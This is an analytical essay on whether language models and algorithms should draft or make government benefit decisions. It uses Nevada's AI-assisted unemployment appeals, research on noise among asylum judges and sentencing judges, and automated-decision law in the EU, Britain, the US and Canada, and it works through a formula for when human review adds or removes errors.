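Nevada uses a language model to help draft rulings on unemployment appeals. Someone who disputes a decision about their benefits can appeal to a referee, a state employee who holds a hearing and issues a written ruling. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the hearings take place over Zoom, and Google's software compares the transcript with similar cases and with state and federal law before it recommends a decision. Gizmodo's *Google's AI will help decide whether unemployed workers get benefits* explains that the state used an existing model, and that the software retrieves material from a database of Nevada's unemployment law and past appeals. The referee then checks the draft and signs or revises it.

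The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported in March 2026, as the state prepared to start, that the tool can draft a ruling in five minutes and that the human check can add 10 to 30 more. Without the tool, a ruling takes from 10 minutes to several hours, so the tool saves a good deal of time on hard appeals and none on the easiest. A critic quoted in Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* said that the saving "only happens if the review is very cursory". That is too strong, but if an appeal used to take three hours because somebody had to work through the evidence, a referee who spends half an hour on it isn't doing that work again.

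Under the contract, the tool's decisions had to be correct 90 percent of the time, as judged by state workers. In tests, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or missed documents, and the agency's director says it has fixed both faults. A 90 percent standard allows one wrong draft in ten, which the referee has to catch. The standard also measures only whether the decisions are right, so a tool could pass even if the reasons it gave had nothing to do with its decisions.

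Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, thinks a human being should work out the reasons for most decisions in response to what the claimant argued, and not only because automated tools make errors. He accepts automation for simple, low-stakes matters, such as a fishing licence, as long as people can appeal to a person. Someone might defend using a language model by comparing it to a clerk who drafts for a judge. Pasquale replies that a clerk has some experience of the world to which she applies the law, while a language model merely predicts the next piece of text. This isn't very persuasive, because how a model produces an argument doesn't settle whether the argument is any good. His better reply is that the judge must still think about the case even when the clerk's draft is excellent.

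Nevada's referee is better placed to do that than most officials who sign a machine's drafts, because she conducted the hearing. If the draft omits the most important thing the claimant told her, she may notice. But people often discover what they think by trying to write it down. A referee who starts to write a refusal and can't make the argument work may realise that she should allow the appeal. She loses that chance if she is given a finished draft. Pasquale passes on a warning that a Nevada court can't substitute its judgment for the referee's, so an error of fact may stand once she has signed the decision.

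Claimants can't opt out of the tool and might not know it is being used, according to *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion column in The Nevada Independent. A claimant who doesn't know that software drafted the reasons has no cause to ask whether the referee agrees with them.

### Whether officials know their own reasons

Defenders of machines reply that human reasons are often rationalisations too. An official may refuse someone on a hunch and then look for a paragraph of the regulation to justify the refusal. The federal judges who avoided the damages cap in the Kansas car accident experiment may have done something similar, if Posner and Saran are right that sympathy for badly injured people motivated the legal arguments.

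Tasioulas has two answers. First, a process can be fully transparent and still be the wrong one, as in the snow example. This argument works well against systems that only find statistical patterns, but less well against a model whose written reasoning does affect its answers. Second, a shared human nature helps people interpret one another. A claimant has some idea of what a tired or prejudiced official might be hiding, and what to ask. She has much less idea of what might mislead a language model, and is unlikely to ask whether the order of the documents in her file affected the decision.

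The reply still seriously weakens the case for preferring officials because they act on the reasons they give. It doesn't make sham reasons acceptable from either officials or automated systems. It also has little bearing on answerability, because an official who misunderstands her own motives can still defend her decision before a tribunal, lose, and accept that she was wrong.

### Who can answer for a decision

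Even if a machine applied the law correctly and legal reasons produced its decisions, Tasioulas would object that it lacks the rational autonomy to commit itself to a decision, and so can't answer for it. He thinks the claimant loses something of value as a result.

In support, he observes that people who strongly disagree with a judgment may still value that the judge took responsibility for it. He also mentions offenders who told the psychologist Mandeep Dhami that they would prefer a human judge to an algorithm, even knowing that the human might make more errors. Dhami takes the opposite view, and the offenders may simply have hoped for mercy.

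A language model has no job or reputation to lose if it wrongly refuses a claim, and it gives up nothing when it apologizes. It can defend the refusal at length and may back down when someone shows that the refusal was wrong, which resembles part of answering for a decision. But by the time claimant B complains, the supplier may have replaced the model, so that a different one defends the decision.

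In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion without assuming that machines can't commit themselves. They leave open whether AI systems can exercise practical judgement, but argue that accountability is part of governing, so a human must remain answerable for some decisions however capable the systems become. However, a person could be answerable for a decision without having made it herself. Engin and colleagues also think that a government fails the public if it declines to use a system that would clearly improve people's lives.

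The usual reply to Tasioulas is that people remain responsible for whatever a machine does, because engineers chose its training data, managers bought it and a minister approved it. Tasioulas calls this "a vitally important point" and agrees that responsibility doesn't disappear, but he thinks its character changes. A judge answers for a decision directly to the person it concerns, while the people responsible for a system answer to everybody it affects, as a group, often for results they never anticipated. The minister can tell claimant B that the system is right in 97 percent of cases and that he stands by it, but he has no view on her question, which was whether nursing her father was good cause.

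The distinction is good, but it allows for a remedy. An official who reads B's file in March can commit herself to a refusal that a machine issued in February, or reverse it. From then on somebody answers for the decision, though B had to ask for this and wait for it. Tasioulas's point is strongest against an agency where nobody ever reviews individual cases.

### Two hundred signatures a day

Some agencies may hope to answer the objection by having an official sign each machine-drafted decision. An official who signs 200 a day, working seven and a half hours without a break, would have two and a quarter minutes for each. At the pace Nevada expects of its reviewers, checking 200 decisions would take between 33 and 100 hours.

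Formally, the official answers for every decision she signs. If B telephones, she can open the file and read the reasons aloud. But if she is honest, she will say that she doesn't remember the case and that nothing in the draft looked wrong. She has committed herself to signing what the system produces, but hardly to refusing B in particular. That makes her answerable for a system over which she has less control than the manager who set her target. She may also take the blame for errors she had no time to find, which protects the people who could have given her more time.

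The kind of decision matters as well as the number. An official can check and sincerely endorse each of 200 grants that depend on a single date, but not each of 200 refusals under "good cause".

In *Carrascalao* (2017), Australia's Federal Court set aside two visa cancellations after finding that the minister had spent at most 43 minutes on both cases, which had more than 700 pages of papers. Pasquale traces the duty behind such rulings to *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), about a bridge that would affect land First Nations women held sacred. A statute required the minister to consider people's representations, but he relied on a summary. The court held that he had to "apply his own mind" to the issues, and one judge said that with only a summary he would be considering "someone else's view" of the representations.

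Pasquale thinks a language model's summary is no better than an assistant's for this purpose. He would require a minister to give personal attention to the arguments that could decide the case, but not to read every page. If there are too many cases for that, he suggests sharing the power among more people. He admits that it is hard to establish afterwards whether somebody thought about a file. The law professor Adam Samaha has considered "thoughtfulness audits", but doubts that auditors could define rubber-stamping or prove it cheaply.

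### Where the law puts responsibility

These cases apply the wider principle that when a statute gives a power to a particular office-holder, that person must exercise it. Otherwise, as Sales puts it, she could "shuffle off responsibility" that is properly hers. English judges have held that even a Home Secretary may not rubber-stamp other people's advice.

If courts applied this principle literally, government could not function, because British statutes routinely give powers to "the Secretary of State", who can't personally decide a million benefit claims. The *Carltona* principle, which solves this problem, is named after a 1943 case in which a company complained that a civil servant, not the minister, had decided to requisition its factory. The Court of Appeal held that officials may use their minister's powers and that their decisions count in law as the minister's own. Lord Greene reasoned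 that the minister answers to Parliament for what officials do, and would also have to answer for giving an important decision to somebody too junior.

That reasoning could support extending the principle to software, since a minister can also answer to Parliament for choosing an unsuitable program. But *Carltona* lets one person's judgment stand in for another's, and a program may not exercise judgment. Sales says that nobody can assume the principle covers an automated system, or that a statute permitting delegation to a person also permits it to software. Courts may also have to ask whether such a system makes a "decision" at all, as the Australian judges did about Pintarich's letter. The doubt largely disappears if the software only helps an official who actually makes the decision. It is less clear whether a court would treat the signature of the official with 200 files as the minister's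 decision or as a rubber stamp.

Some legislatures have removed doubt about whether a computer may lawfully make a decision. Daly, in *Accountable Automated Decision-making*, cites Britain's Social Security Act 1998 and Canada's immigration statute. The British act allows a computer to make benefit decisions if one of the minister's officers is responsible for its operation. Somebody must therefore answer for the system, but at that stage nobody has to answer for the decision on an individual claim. Tasioulas finds this arrangement inadequate. Daly questions how much such provisions achieve, because the agency still has to comply with the rest of administrative law. If a British program refused a claimant benefits without considering her hospital stay, for example, the agency could not defend the refusal merely by showing that the law allowed a computer to decide.

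### Legal personhood for AI

A more radical proposal is to give AI systems rights or legal personality, so that they could bear responsibility themselves. Leo XIV (2026) warned against this in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address to AI researchers at the Vatican on 30 October. He said that machines are tools and not persons, and that giving them legal personality could obscure human responsibility and leave people who are harmed facing an entity without a face.

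A benefits agency is already a faceless legal person, and this helps claimants more than it harms them. They can sue the agency, which has money and must obey the court. If an AI system were also a legal person, it would need its own funds or insurance to be similarly useful to claimants, and until it had them the agency could blame the system. After Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a bereaved passenger about fares, a British Columbia tribunal in 2024 understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument and made the airline pay. If the law had recognised the chatbot as a person, the passenger might have been left with a claim against a program that had no money.

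## The arbitrariness and bias of human officials

An official who must answer for her decisions may still decide on a whim, and claimants do not choose their officials. Suppose claimant B's letter about her dying father reaches an official who nursed her own mother and excuses most carers. The official at the next desk thinks anybody can find ten minutes for a form and refuses most of them. Both would read the letter carefully, give reasons and defend the decision before a tribunal. Whether B keeps her income then depends on the order in which a clerk hands out the files.

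Defenders of human officials describe what an official can do at her best. Critics reply that no agency can employ only officials like that, and that when thousands of ordinary officials have discretion, the outcome of a case depends on which official handles it.

### Occasions, levels and patterns

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the business scholar Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein developed this reply in their book *Noise* (2021). *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the book, describes a game they use to distinguish noise from bias. A player tries to press a stopwatch every ten seconds without looking at it. If the presses come after 8, 12, 9 and 11 seconds, the average is right and the scatter is noise. If they all come after about 12 seconds, the presses show little noise but a clear bias. A benefits office's decisions can be both noisy and biased.

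Noise between occasions arises when the same official would decide the same case differently at another time. Tasioulas gives the example of a judge whose football team lost at the weekend. Noise between deciders, which the book calls level noise, arises because some officials are generally stricter than others. One official might excuse 70 percent of late reports and a colleague 30 percent.

Pattern noise is harder to spot. Sunstein (2023), in *Using Algorithms in Governance*, imagines a judge who doubts people claiming benefits for depression or anxiety but believes those with chronic pain, and a second judge who does the reverse. They might approve the same share of claims, so a manager who compared only their approval rates would find nothing wrong. The book treats pattern noise as contributing more to total noise than level noise does.

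People harmed by noise can seldom tell, because it becomes visible only when somebody compares many similar decisions. B sees only her own letter, and the tribunal that hears her appeal sees only her file. If the letter gives plausible reasons, neither has cause to suspect that another official would have excused her.

### Asylum judges

Some of the best evidence comes from American immigration judges, who decide asylum claims and work for the Justice Department. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, analysed about 140,000 decisions by 225 of these judges over four and a half years, and 133,000 by 884 asylum officers, who handle many claims at an earlier stage. In their best-known comparison, Colombian applicants had a 5 percent chance of winning before one Miami judge and an 88 percent chance before another in the same courthouse. The officers' decisions also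 varied. In one regional office, some granted asylum to no Chinese applicants and others to as many as 68 percent.

The gaps between judges have persisted. *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), by TRAC, a nonprofit group that analyses American government records, covers six years of decisions up to August 2025. In San Francisco, the most generous judge granted 97.1 percent of asylum claims and the strictest granted 4.8 percent. In New York, the rates ranged from 2.6 to 92.4 percent.

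The judges may have heard different cases. This is a good reason not to compare a judge in San Francisco with one in Houston, because applicants from different countries settle in different places and some cities have more immigration lawyers, but it is a much weaker objection to comparing judges within one court. TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024) explains that if a court assigns cases at random, judges who each hear enough of them will get roughly the same mix of strong and weak claims. TRAC therefore publishes rates only for judges who have decided at least 100 claims. Some judges handle specialised lists, which weakens the comparison, and the Miami figures are useful partly because they hold nationality constant.

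Ramji-Nogales and her co-authors also found that grant rates varied with the judge's sex and previous career. Neither is evidence of whether an applicant faces persecution at home. Some of the variation surely reflects differences between cases, but it is hard to believe that those differences explain a gap of 90 percentage points between colleagues in the same court.

### Sentencing after 2005

American criminal sentencing, unlike asylum, provides a case where the deciders' discretion changed, though sentences are not administrative decisions. For almost two decades, federal guidelines largely bound judges to a range of sentences. In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory.

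Yang (2014), in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, linked almost 400,000 defendants to the judges who sentenced them. Because courts assign cases to judges at random, defendants before different judges should be alike on average. Yang found that sentencing differences between judges had doubled since the guidelines became advisory, which gave judges more discretion.

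Researchers disagree about whether *Booker* also brought more racial bias. Yang (2015), in *Free at Last?*, found that after *Booker* black defendants received two months more in prison compared with white defendants, an increase of 4 percent in the average sentence. A study in the American Judges Association's *The Effects of United States v. Booker* (2013) found no evidence of increased racial disparity. Its researchers followed cases from arrest because, they argued, studies that begin at sentencing miss prosecutors' earlier decisions. If prosecutors bring heavier charges against black suspects, for example, comparing people convicted on the same charge will hide part of the difference in treatment. *Free at Last?* reports that others found disparities grew only after later Supreme Court rulings loosened the guidelines further.

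The two disputes are separate because differences between judges can double while the average gap between black and white defendants stays the same, if some judges become harsher on black defendants and others more lenient. An agency that checks only its averages for discrimination could miss this.

### Disability examiners

Benefits offices have the same problem on a smaller scale. To study whether American disability insurance discourages work, the economists Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and Alexander Strand used the differences between strict and lenient initial examiners as a natural experiment. In 2013 they estimated that for 23 percent of applicants, getting the benefit depended on which examiner they drew.

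Officials therefore make no difference to the outcome for most applicants. But the remaining quarter or so are the applicants whose cases, like B's, call for judgment, which defenders of human officials most want to keep.

### Noise as a rule-of-law complaint

Ramji-Nogales and her co-authors see noise as a failure of the rule of law itself. In their view, the essence of the rule of law is that general norms decide cases, not the adjudicator's personal attitudes. On this view, noise is more than an inefficiency to be weighed against the dignity of dealing with a person.

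Tasioulas distinguishes two ways in which noise might violate congruence. If "good cause" properly understood covers B, the man at the second desk has misapplied the law, and his refusal is a plain breach. If the standard leaves room for either answer, both officials have acted lawfully, and the complaint is that two people in the same position got different results. Tasioulas notes that intuitions differ about whether this second case involves a moral defect at all, but he is willing to count it as a rule-of-law concern because the ideal has always involved curbing arbitrary power.

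B has a strong complaint in either case, because she can't plan around the order of the files as she could around a published deadline or even a harsh policy on carers.

Noise also weakens the dignity arguments on their own terms. One of the more convincing versions of the German object formula was that the state treats someone as an object when nothing she could say would make any difference. Applicants before the New York judge who granted 2.6 percent of claims get a hearing in front of a human being, but almost nothing they say there changes the result, while what applicants say to another judge in the same building nearly always does. An applicant may find it insulting to be told that the procedure exists out of respect for her when it gives her so little chance of affecting the decision.

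### The case for algorithms

Sunstein's answer is to use algorithms, which "give the same answer every time, so they cannot be noisy." He concedes that they may be biased or badly mistaken. *Governing by Algorithm?* (Sunstein 2022) adds that they can reproduce discrimination in their data or in whatever they are meant to predict. To decide when to use them, he compares the harm from errors and the resources spent on making decisions. Where officials often make mistakes and an algorithm makes fewer, an agency should consider using the algorithm, perhaps only to advise officials. The comparison depends on how much each kind of error matters, so somebody must first decide whether it is worse to refuse a deserving claimant or to pay an undeserving one.

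Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, makes the argument in more legal terms. Much of administrative law exists to control officials who might be careless, corrupt or inclined to put their own preferences ahead of the statute. A program has no interests of its own, so if its designers follow the statute, it may carry out the legislature's instructions more faithfully than several thousand employees would. Coglianese worries that automated government will lack empathy, but warns against overstating how much empathy people get from government now.

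Refusing a better tool also harms people. Huq mentions Flint, Michigan, which had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. In 2018 the city gave in to pressure from residents and went back to having people choose where to dig, which found defective pipes far less often. Although choosing where to dig is not an administrative decision about a person, an agency would be making a similar mistake if it kept human officials to show respect for claimants, knowing that the officials wrongly refuse more claimants than a tool would.

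### Whether human faults favour machines

Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, call this the "Awful Human Argument". They object that even if officials are bad at judging people, that doesn't show that machines are good at it. Machines make a different kind of decision from human officials, and Solove and Matsumi liken comparing the two to comparing apples to oranges, "not rotten apples to fresh ones".

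They think the main difference is that software favours what people can count. When a report is late, the number of days can be measured exactly but the state of a daughter who has slept three hours a night can't, so the days may come to dominate the decision. They also deny that every decision has a correct answer against which to measure error. There is a correct answer to whether somebody committed a crime, but the length of the sentence should depend on what punishment is for, and a tool that predicts reoffending can't settle how much weight reoffending deserves. On this view, part of what Sunstein calls noise may reflect a society's disagreement about its values.

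The logical point is right, and Sunstein could accept it, since he also asks for comparisons. The claims about machines are more dated. Solove and Matsumi wrote that machines at the time could not incorporate value judgments into decisions, and they had mainly scoring systems in mind. A language model can process B's account of her nights as text, without first turning it into a number. But studies of how models apply standards give some reason to doubt that it would give her account the right weight.

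The appeal to society's disagreements is weaker still. If people disagree about how much to expect of carers, a legislature can settle the question or an agency can publish a policy. Letting the answer depend on which official handles the case imposes one opinion on some carers and the other on the rest, which does not represent both opinions fairly.

There can be good reasons for different outcomes, including equity and mercy. Tasioulas objects that Sunstein and his co-authors are wrong to regard any freedom to depart from rules as a source of noise. Whether that freedom creates noise depends on whether there are sound reasons to depart and whether officials reliably follow them. This correction is fair, but it doesn't justify the disparity between asylum judges. If two colleagues with similar caseloads grant 5 percent and 88 percent of claims, they can't both be following the same reasons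 well.

### One error repeated in every case

Solove and Matsumi's more serious objection is based on scale and resembles Diver's point about pervasiveness. They conclude that "if bias is inconsistent, it is not as bad as consistent bias", because a biased program applies the same bias to every case.

Whether that is true depends on whose bias the program picks up. Suppose 10 of an agency's 100 officials refuse every carer and the other 90 excuse every carer, so one carer in ten loses her benefit. The agency trains a machine-learning system on these decisions without telling it which official made which. The system estimates that a carer has a 90 percent chance of being excused, and if the agency excuses everyone above 50 percent, no carer loses her benefit. If 60 of the officials refuse carers instead, the estimate is 40 percent and every carer loses her benefit, including the four in ten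 whom officials would have excused. Automation of this kind applies the majority's practice to everyone, which is an improvement only where the majority was right.

Unusual cases are riskier. The agency may have only three old files about people who nursed a dying neighbour, and the same harsh official may have decided all three. The system could then learn her opinion as if it were the agency's. The review of *Noise* makes the related point that a system trained on noisy decisions may simply make the noise permanent. Its decisions would look consistent, but only because three people's bad luck in being assigned a harsh official had become a standing bias against anyone like them.

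A program's consistent error is at least easier to find, by rerunning the program on altered files, and a single repair helps every later claimant. But someone must be willing to make the repair. And a claimant who loses before one official can sometimes hope for a better result from another, which she can't do if the same program decides both her applications.

The immigration courts since 2025 show why consistency is a poor goal by itself. According to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), judges denied 94 percent of asylum cases in June 2026. Judges can differ less when nearly everyone loses, and a court that denied every applicant would be perfectly consistent. Grant rates were already falling under President Biden, and changes in cases and policy may account for some of the later fall. But the bench has also changed. In two fiscal years,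 279 judges were fired or resigned, a number equal to about 38 percent of those in post beforehand. Of the 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout the six years covered, three-quarters now deny a larger share than they did at the start, by an average of 33 percentage points.

A government can make a program's decisions harsher just by changing a threshold. Changing the immigration courts took longer and left a public record of dismissals. Having many officials therefore partly protects people against a sudden order from above, though events suggest that this protection doesn't last very long.

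### Whether language models give the same answer every time

Sunstein's claim is true of coded rules, since a program that compares 31 with 30 gets the same result every time. The claim is nearly true of a trained machine-learning system. But the agency will probably retrain the system from time to time, and as the review of *Noise* points out, training can involve chance, so the same data may produce a different system. A claimant refused in March might have succeeded under the version used in April.

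Language models, however, usually choose each piece of an answer with some randomness, so the same file can lead to different decisions. In Posner and Saran's war crimes experiment, GPT-4o sometimes upheld and sometimes reversed the conviction when given the same version of the case.

Developers can reduce the randomness in a language model's answers by having it always choose the most likely next piece of text. In 2025 Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme tested leading models this way on 500 difficult questions drawn from real court cases. The models still sometimes favored one party and then, given the same question, the other.

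Newer models may be steadier, as GPT-5 was in Posner and Saran's car accident case. But that is only one case, and a steady model can still be inaccurate. GPT-4.1 was just as steady there and was wrong half the time.

Repetition is also the easier part of the test. An agency can run each file ten times and send those with split results to an official. Variation with wording is harder to deal with, because two claimants never submit identical files. Suppose another woman nursed a dying father for the same month as B and reported on the same day. Their cases are legally alike, but B writes two clear pages and the other woman writes five lines with the dates in the wrong order. Suttle's experiment with stronger and weaker advocates suggests that this difference in writing could matter a good deal.

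Sunstein's claim is about identical inputs, and coded rules turn like cases into identical inputs by discarding nearly everything about them. B and the other woman both become the number 31. A language model takes in the whole letter, so it can allow for the dying father, but the spelling and the order of the paragraphs could also affect its decision. Some noise may be unavoidable in a system that can take in what people say.

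Irrelevant factors sway officials too, probably more than they sway models, but nobody has compared the two on the same benefit claims. The effect is easier to measure in a model. An agency could rewrite a thousand old letters in different styles, keep the facts the same, and count how many decisions changed. Measuring it in asylum judges took years of records and random assignment of cases.

### Quieter officials

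An agency may be able to reduce noise without replacing its officials. *Refugee Roulette* recommends better training and stronger, more independent appeals. It rejects quotas, which would make judges grant a set share of claims whatever the merits.

Some evidence suggests that such efforts work for a while. TRAC reports that the immigration courts once made a concerted attempt, at the Attorney General's urging, to narrow the differences between judges, and that it appeared to succeed while it lasted. Since 2006, judges have also been able to look up their own denial rates on TRAC's site and compare them with other judges' rates. But by 2016 a growing backlog had put judges under pressure to decide faster. TRAC suspects that this undid some of the progress, because hurried judges have less time for training and for discussing hard cases with colleagues.

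Appeals are a weaker remedy than they seem, because many claimants never bring one and an appeal body that looks only at B's file will see a reasonable refusal. Published guidance that covers carers like B addresses the cause more directly, since both desks will then probably excuse her. The sentencing guidelines suggest that guidance is most effective when officials must follow it, but the more tightly it binds them, the less judgment they can exercise. Kahneman and his co-authors expect officials to resist for that reason, since people who lose their discretion may feel like cogs in a machine.

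Another method leaves officials' discretion intact. Two officials could decide each doubtful case without seeing each other's answers, and a third could decide where they disagree. One unusually strict official could then no longer refuse B alone. Having two officials decide would roughly double the staff time for those cases, so the agency would need a way to pick them out. A language model could help by searching closed files for pairs of claimants with similar facts and opposite results. Officials would still decide every case, but an official who had refused one claimant would have to explain why, when a colleague had excused another whose case was the same in every respect that mattered.

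## What a right to a human decision would require

An agency may train its officials better or assign two of them to doubtful cases, but it can stop when money runs short. Many lawyers want a protection that claimants can insist on, which they call a right to a human decision. This is a legal claim to have a person, and not only a machine, decide or reconsider one's case. The phrase covers several arrangements, which differ in cost and in what the claimant gets.

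### Four jobs for an official

Suppose a program is about to stop benefits for the woman who reported her move on day 31. The agency could have an official read her file and decide the case first. Tasioulas's argument requires this human first decision because he wants the person who decides to commit herself to the result. The argument from recognition also requires it, because that argument concerns the act of deciding. A human first decision also protects claimants who would never complain. But it is the most expensive arrangement, and it makes every claimant's income depend on which official gets her file.

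Alternatively, the machine could decide and an official could reconsider the case if the claimant asks. Human review on request would satisfy the English rule against fettering discretion, which requires somebody to listen to people with something new to say. It would also provide most of what Diver means by contestability. Whether it leaves room for equity and mercy depends on the reviewer's powers. If she may only check that the program applied the deadline correctly, she cannot excuse a claimant who missed a 30-day limit by one day.

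With human sign-off, an official approves each result the machine produces. This may satisfy a statute that gives a particular office-holder the power to decide. An official who has an hour for each case, the whole file and the authority to reject the draft comes close to making a first decision, but one who signs 200 drafts a day does not.

The agency could also let the claimant talk to a human who has no say in the result. Coglianese's right to empathy requires roughly this, and the Institute for Ethics in AI's *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction* raises the possibility of a more general right to deal with people. Claimant B could tell such a person about her father, which would meet her wish for acknowledgement. Claimant A would gain little unless the person could add the hospital stay to her file.

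### From a French statute to Article 22

France legislated first, with a 1978 law on data processing. It barred courts from basing a judgement of someone's conduct on automated processing that described the person's profile or personality, and a second clause dealt with administrative decisions. In 1995 an EU directive required member states to create a similar right against solely automated decisions that evaluated "certain personal aspects". Huq found little sign that either had much practical effect. Both were aimed at profiling, so they probably would not have covered a program that only counted the days since a house move.

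Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, is wider. It gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" where the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, whether or not it involves profiling. Scholars disagreed about whether people had to invoke this right to be protected by it. The EU Court of Justice settled the question in 2023 in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. According to Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, Article 22 now works as a prohibition with exceptions, so an agency needs a lawful basis for its automated decisions even if nobody has objected. That reading helps Claimant A, who was in no condition to object.

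The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, explicitly consented to by the person, or authorised by law. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, point out that this gives humans two different roles. A human has to take part in the decision if no exception applies, but may be involved only on request if one does. The regulation expressly guarantees the right to make that request only under the contract and consent exceptions. For decisions authorised by law, the exception a benefits agency would normally use, it requires "suitable measures" and leaves each country to define them, so a benefits claimant has a less clear right to human attention than a bank's customer.

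Mike finds that European courts and regulators do not let an agency avoid Article 22 by adding an official who approves everything. Review does not count if the reviewer has no criteria for interpreting the output or no authority to depart from it, and a score can itself count as the decision if it largely shapes what follows. So a system that gives claimant B a 34 percent chance of being excused may have made an automated decision, even though an official typed the refusal. But claimants will struggle to use this rule. Lazcoz and de Hert note that nobody has a right to learn who the human in the process was, so B may be unable to discover that the official did nothing more than type her refusal.

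### Involvement that switches the safeguards off

Britain inherited Article 22 and has now replaced it. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose changes took full effect on 5 February 2026, generally lets organisations make significant decisions by machine, provided they inform the person about the decision and let her make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. The data protection regulator, quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026), describes the change as one "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". In its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee*, the legal charity Public Law Project objected that the bill removed the existing right for most decisions. That is true of the right to have a human make the first decision. On review, the British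 text is stronger than the European one, because it also provides for human intervention where a law authorises the automated decision.

The older restriction still applies to sensitive data, including health data. A program that compares two dates to decide whether a report was late arguably uses no health data. A better program that considered claimant A's hospital stay certainly would, so the stricter rule might apply only to the better program. The agency could probably still run it, since the Act makes an exception for decisions that a law requires or authorises and that serve a substantial public interest.

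The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". A minister may specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, what counts as meaningful. According to LOTI's report on public bodies' use of AI, *Humans in the lead* (2026), human review determines whether the rules on solely automated decisions apply, and data protection law may also require it. An agency that wants to avoid those rules therefore has a good reason to employ a reviewer but less reason to give her enough time. The regulator's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

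The United States has no equivalent of Article 22. Wisconsin's Supreme Court came close in 2016, when it held that a risk score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can safely stay in the community. Federal policy imposes extra safeguards on AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, complains that the Department of Homeland Security avoids these safeguards by pointing out that a human reviews the output. Froude, an analyst at an advocacy organisation, argues that nobody can review an output independently after seeing it. That seems too strong, since people read a colleague's memo and disagree with it every day. But the complaint about the policy is sound, because if an official's signature is enough to remove the safeguards,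 even agencies with the most careless reviewers can avoid them.

Canada has largely avoided this problem. Its federal *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that support decisions as well as those that make them, and the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that this includes cases where an officer makes the final decision. Before using a system, a department completes an *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, which assigns the system one of four levels. The level depends on how the system could affect people's rights, health and economic interests, how long the effects would last and whether they are reversible. The directive sets safeguards for each level. The system may decide alone at the two lower levels, but a human must make the final decision at the two higher ones.

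Software that can cost disabled people their income might well reach one of the higher levels. But the department assesses the system as a whole, so it would treat claimant B's disputed excuse and an undisputed report from day 12 the same way. Even when a human makes the final decision, that person may simply sign off on the software's result.

### When a reviewer adds errors

These laws rely on human reviewers to improve on the machine. Whether a reviewer does so depends on three numbers. Let e be the share of cases the machine gets wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and r the share of the machine's correct decisions that she wrongly reverses. Per case, she removes c × e errors and adds r × (1 − e), so review reduces the number of errors only if

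c × e > r × (1 − e)

Suppose a program decides 10,000 cases and gets 8 percent, or 800, wrong. A human reviewer corrects half of those errors, leaving 400. If she also wrongly reverses 6 percent of the 9,200 correct decisions, she adds 552 errors and the total rises to 952. If she wrongly reverses only 2 percent, she adds 184 and the total falls to 584. The total stays at 800 if she wrongly reverses about 4.3 percent.

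A reviewer who leaves 94 percent of correct decisions alone still does harm, because there are far more correct decisions to spoil than errors to fix. The problem gets worse as the program becomes more accurate. If its error rate falls to 2 percent, it makes 200 errors in 10,000 decisions. The more careful reviewer, who helped before, corrects 100 of those errors but spoils 196 correct decisions, so 296 decisions end up wrong instead of 200.

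Review on request changes the number of errors because officials no longer see every case. Suppose 500 people ask for a review of the original program's decisions, and it wronged 200 of them. Even the less careful reviewer then helps, correcting 100 errors and adding 18, so the total falls from 800 to 718. But review on request works only if the people who ask are likelier than others to have been wronged. If the program had wronged just 8 percent of the 500, she would correct 20 errors and add about 28. Huq's warning about undeserving people who appeal is in effect a doubt about the share of appellants who were wronged. An agency could estimate that share by having experts re-examine a sample of appeals.

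Some errors also matter more than others. Suppose all 10,000 decisions are refusals. In that case, the reviewer who raises the total number of errors to 952 grants benefits to 400 people who were entitled to them and 552 who were not. A legislature that considers a wrongful refusal twice as bad as a wrongful payment should want to keep her.

The formula does not apply where the law allows more than one answer. If two careful officials could lawfully disagree about whether claimant B had good cause, a reviewer who reverses the machine neither corrects an error nor makes one. The choice of who decides such a case has to rest on arguments about authority and answerability.

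### What reviewers do in practice

Automation bias reduces both c and r. A reviewer who approves everything scores zero on both, so she adds expense without changing any decisions. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people did simulated flight tasks, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid missed events when it failed to flag them, and some followed its wrong advice even though their other instruments contradicted it.

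Findings about pilots' excessive deference to automation may not apply to officials who review files, and Huq wrote in 2020 that there was no strong evidence of this effect with machine learning. Later evidence is mixed. In experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. This result counts against a special deference to machines, but people may defer too readily to both.

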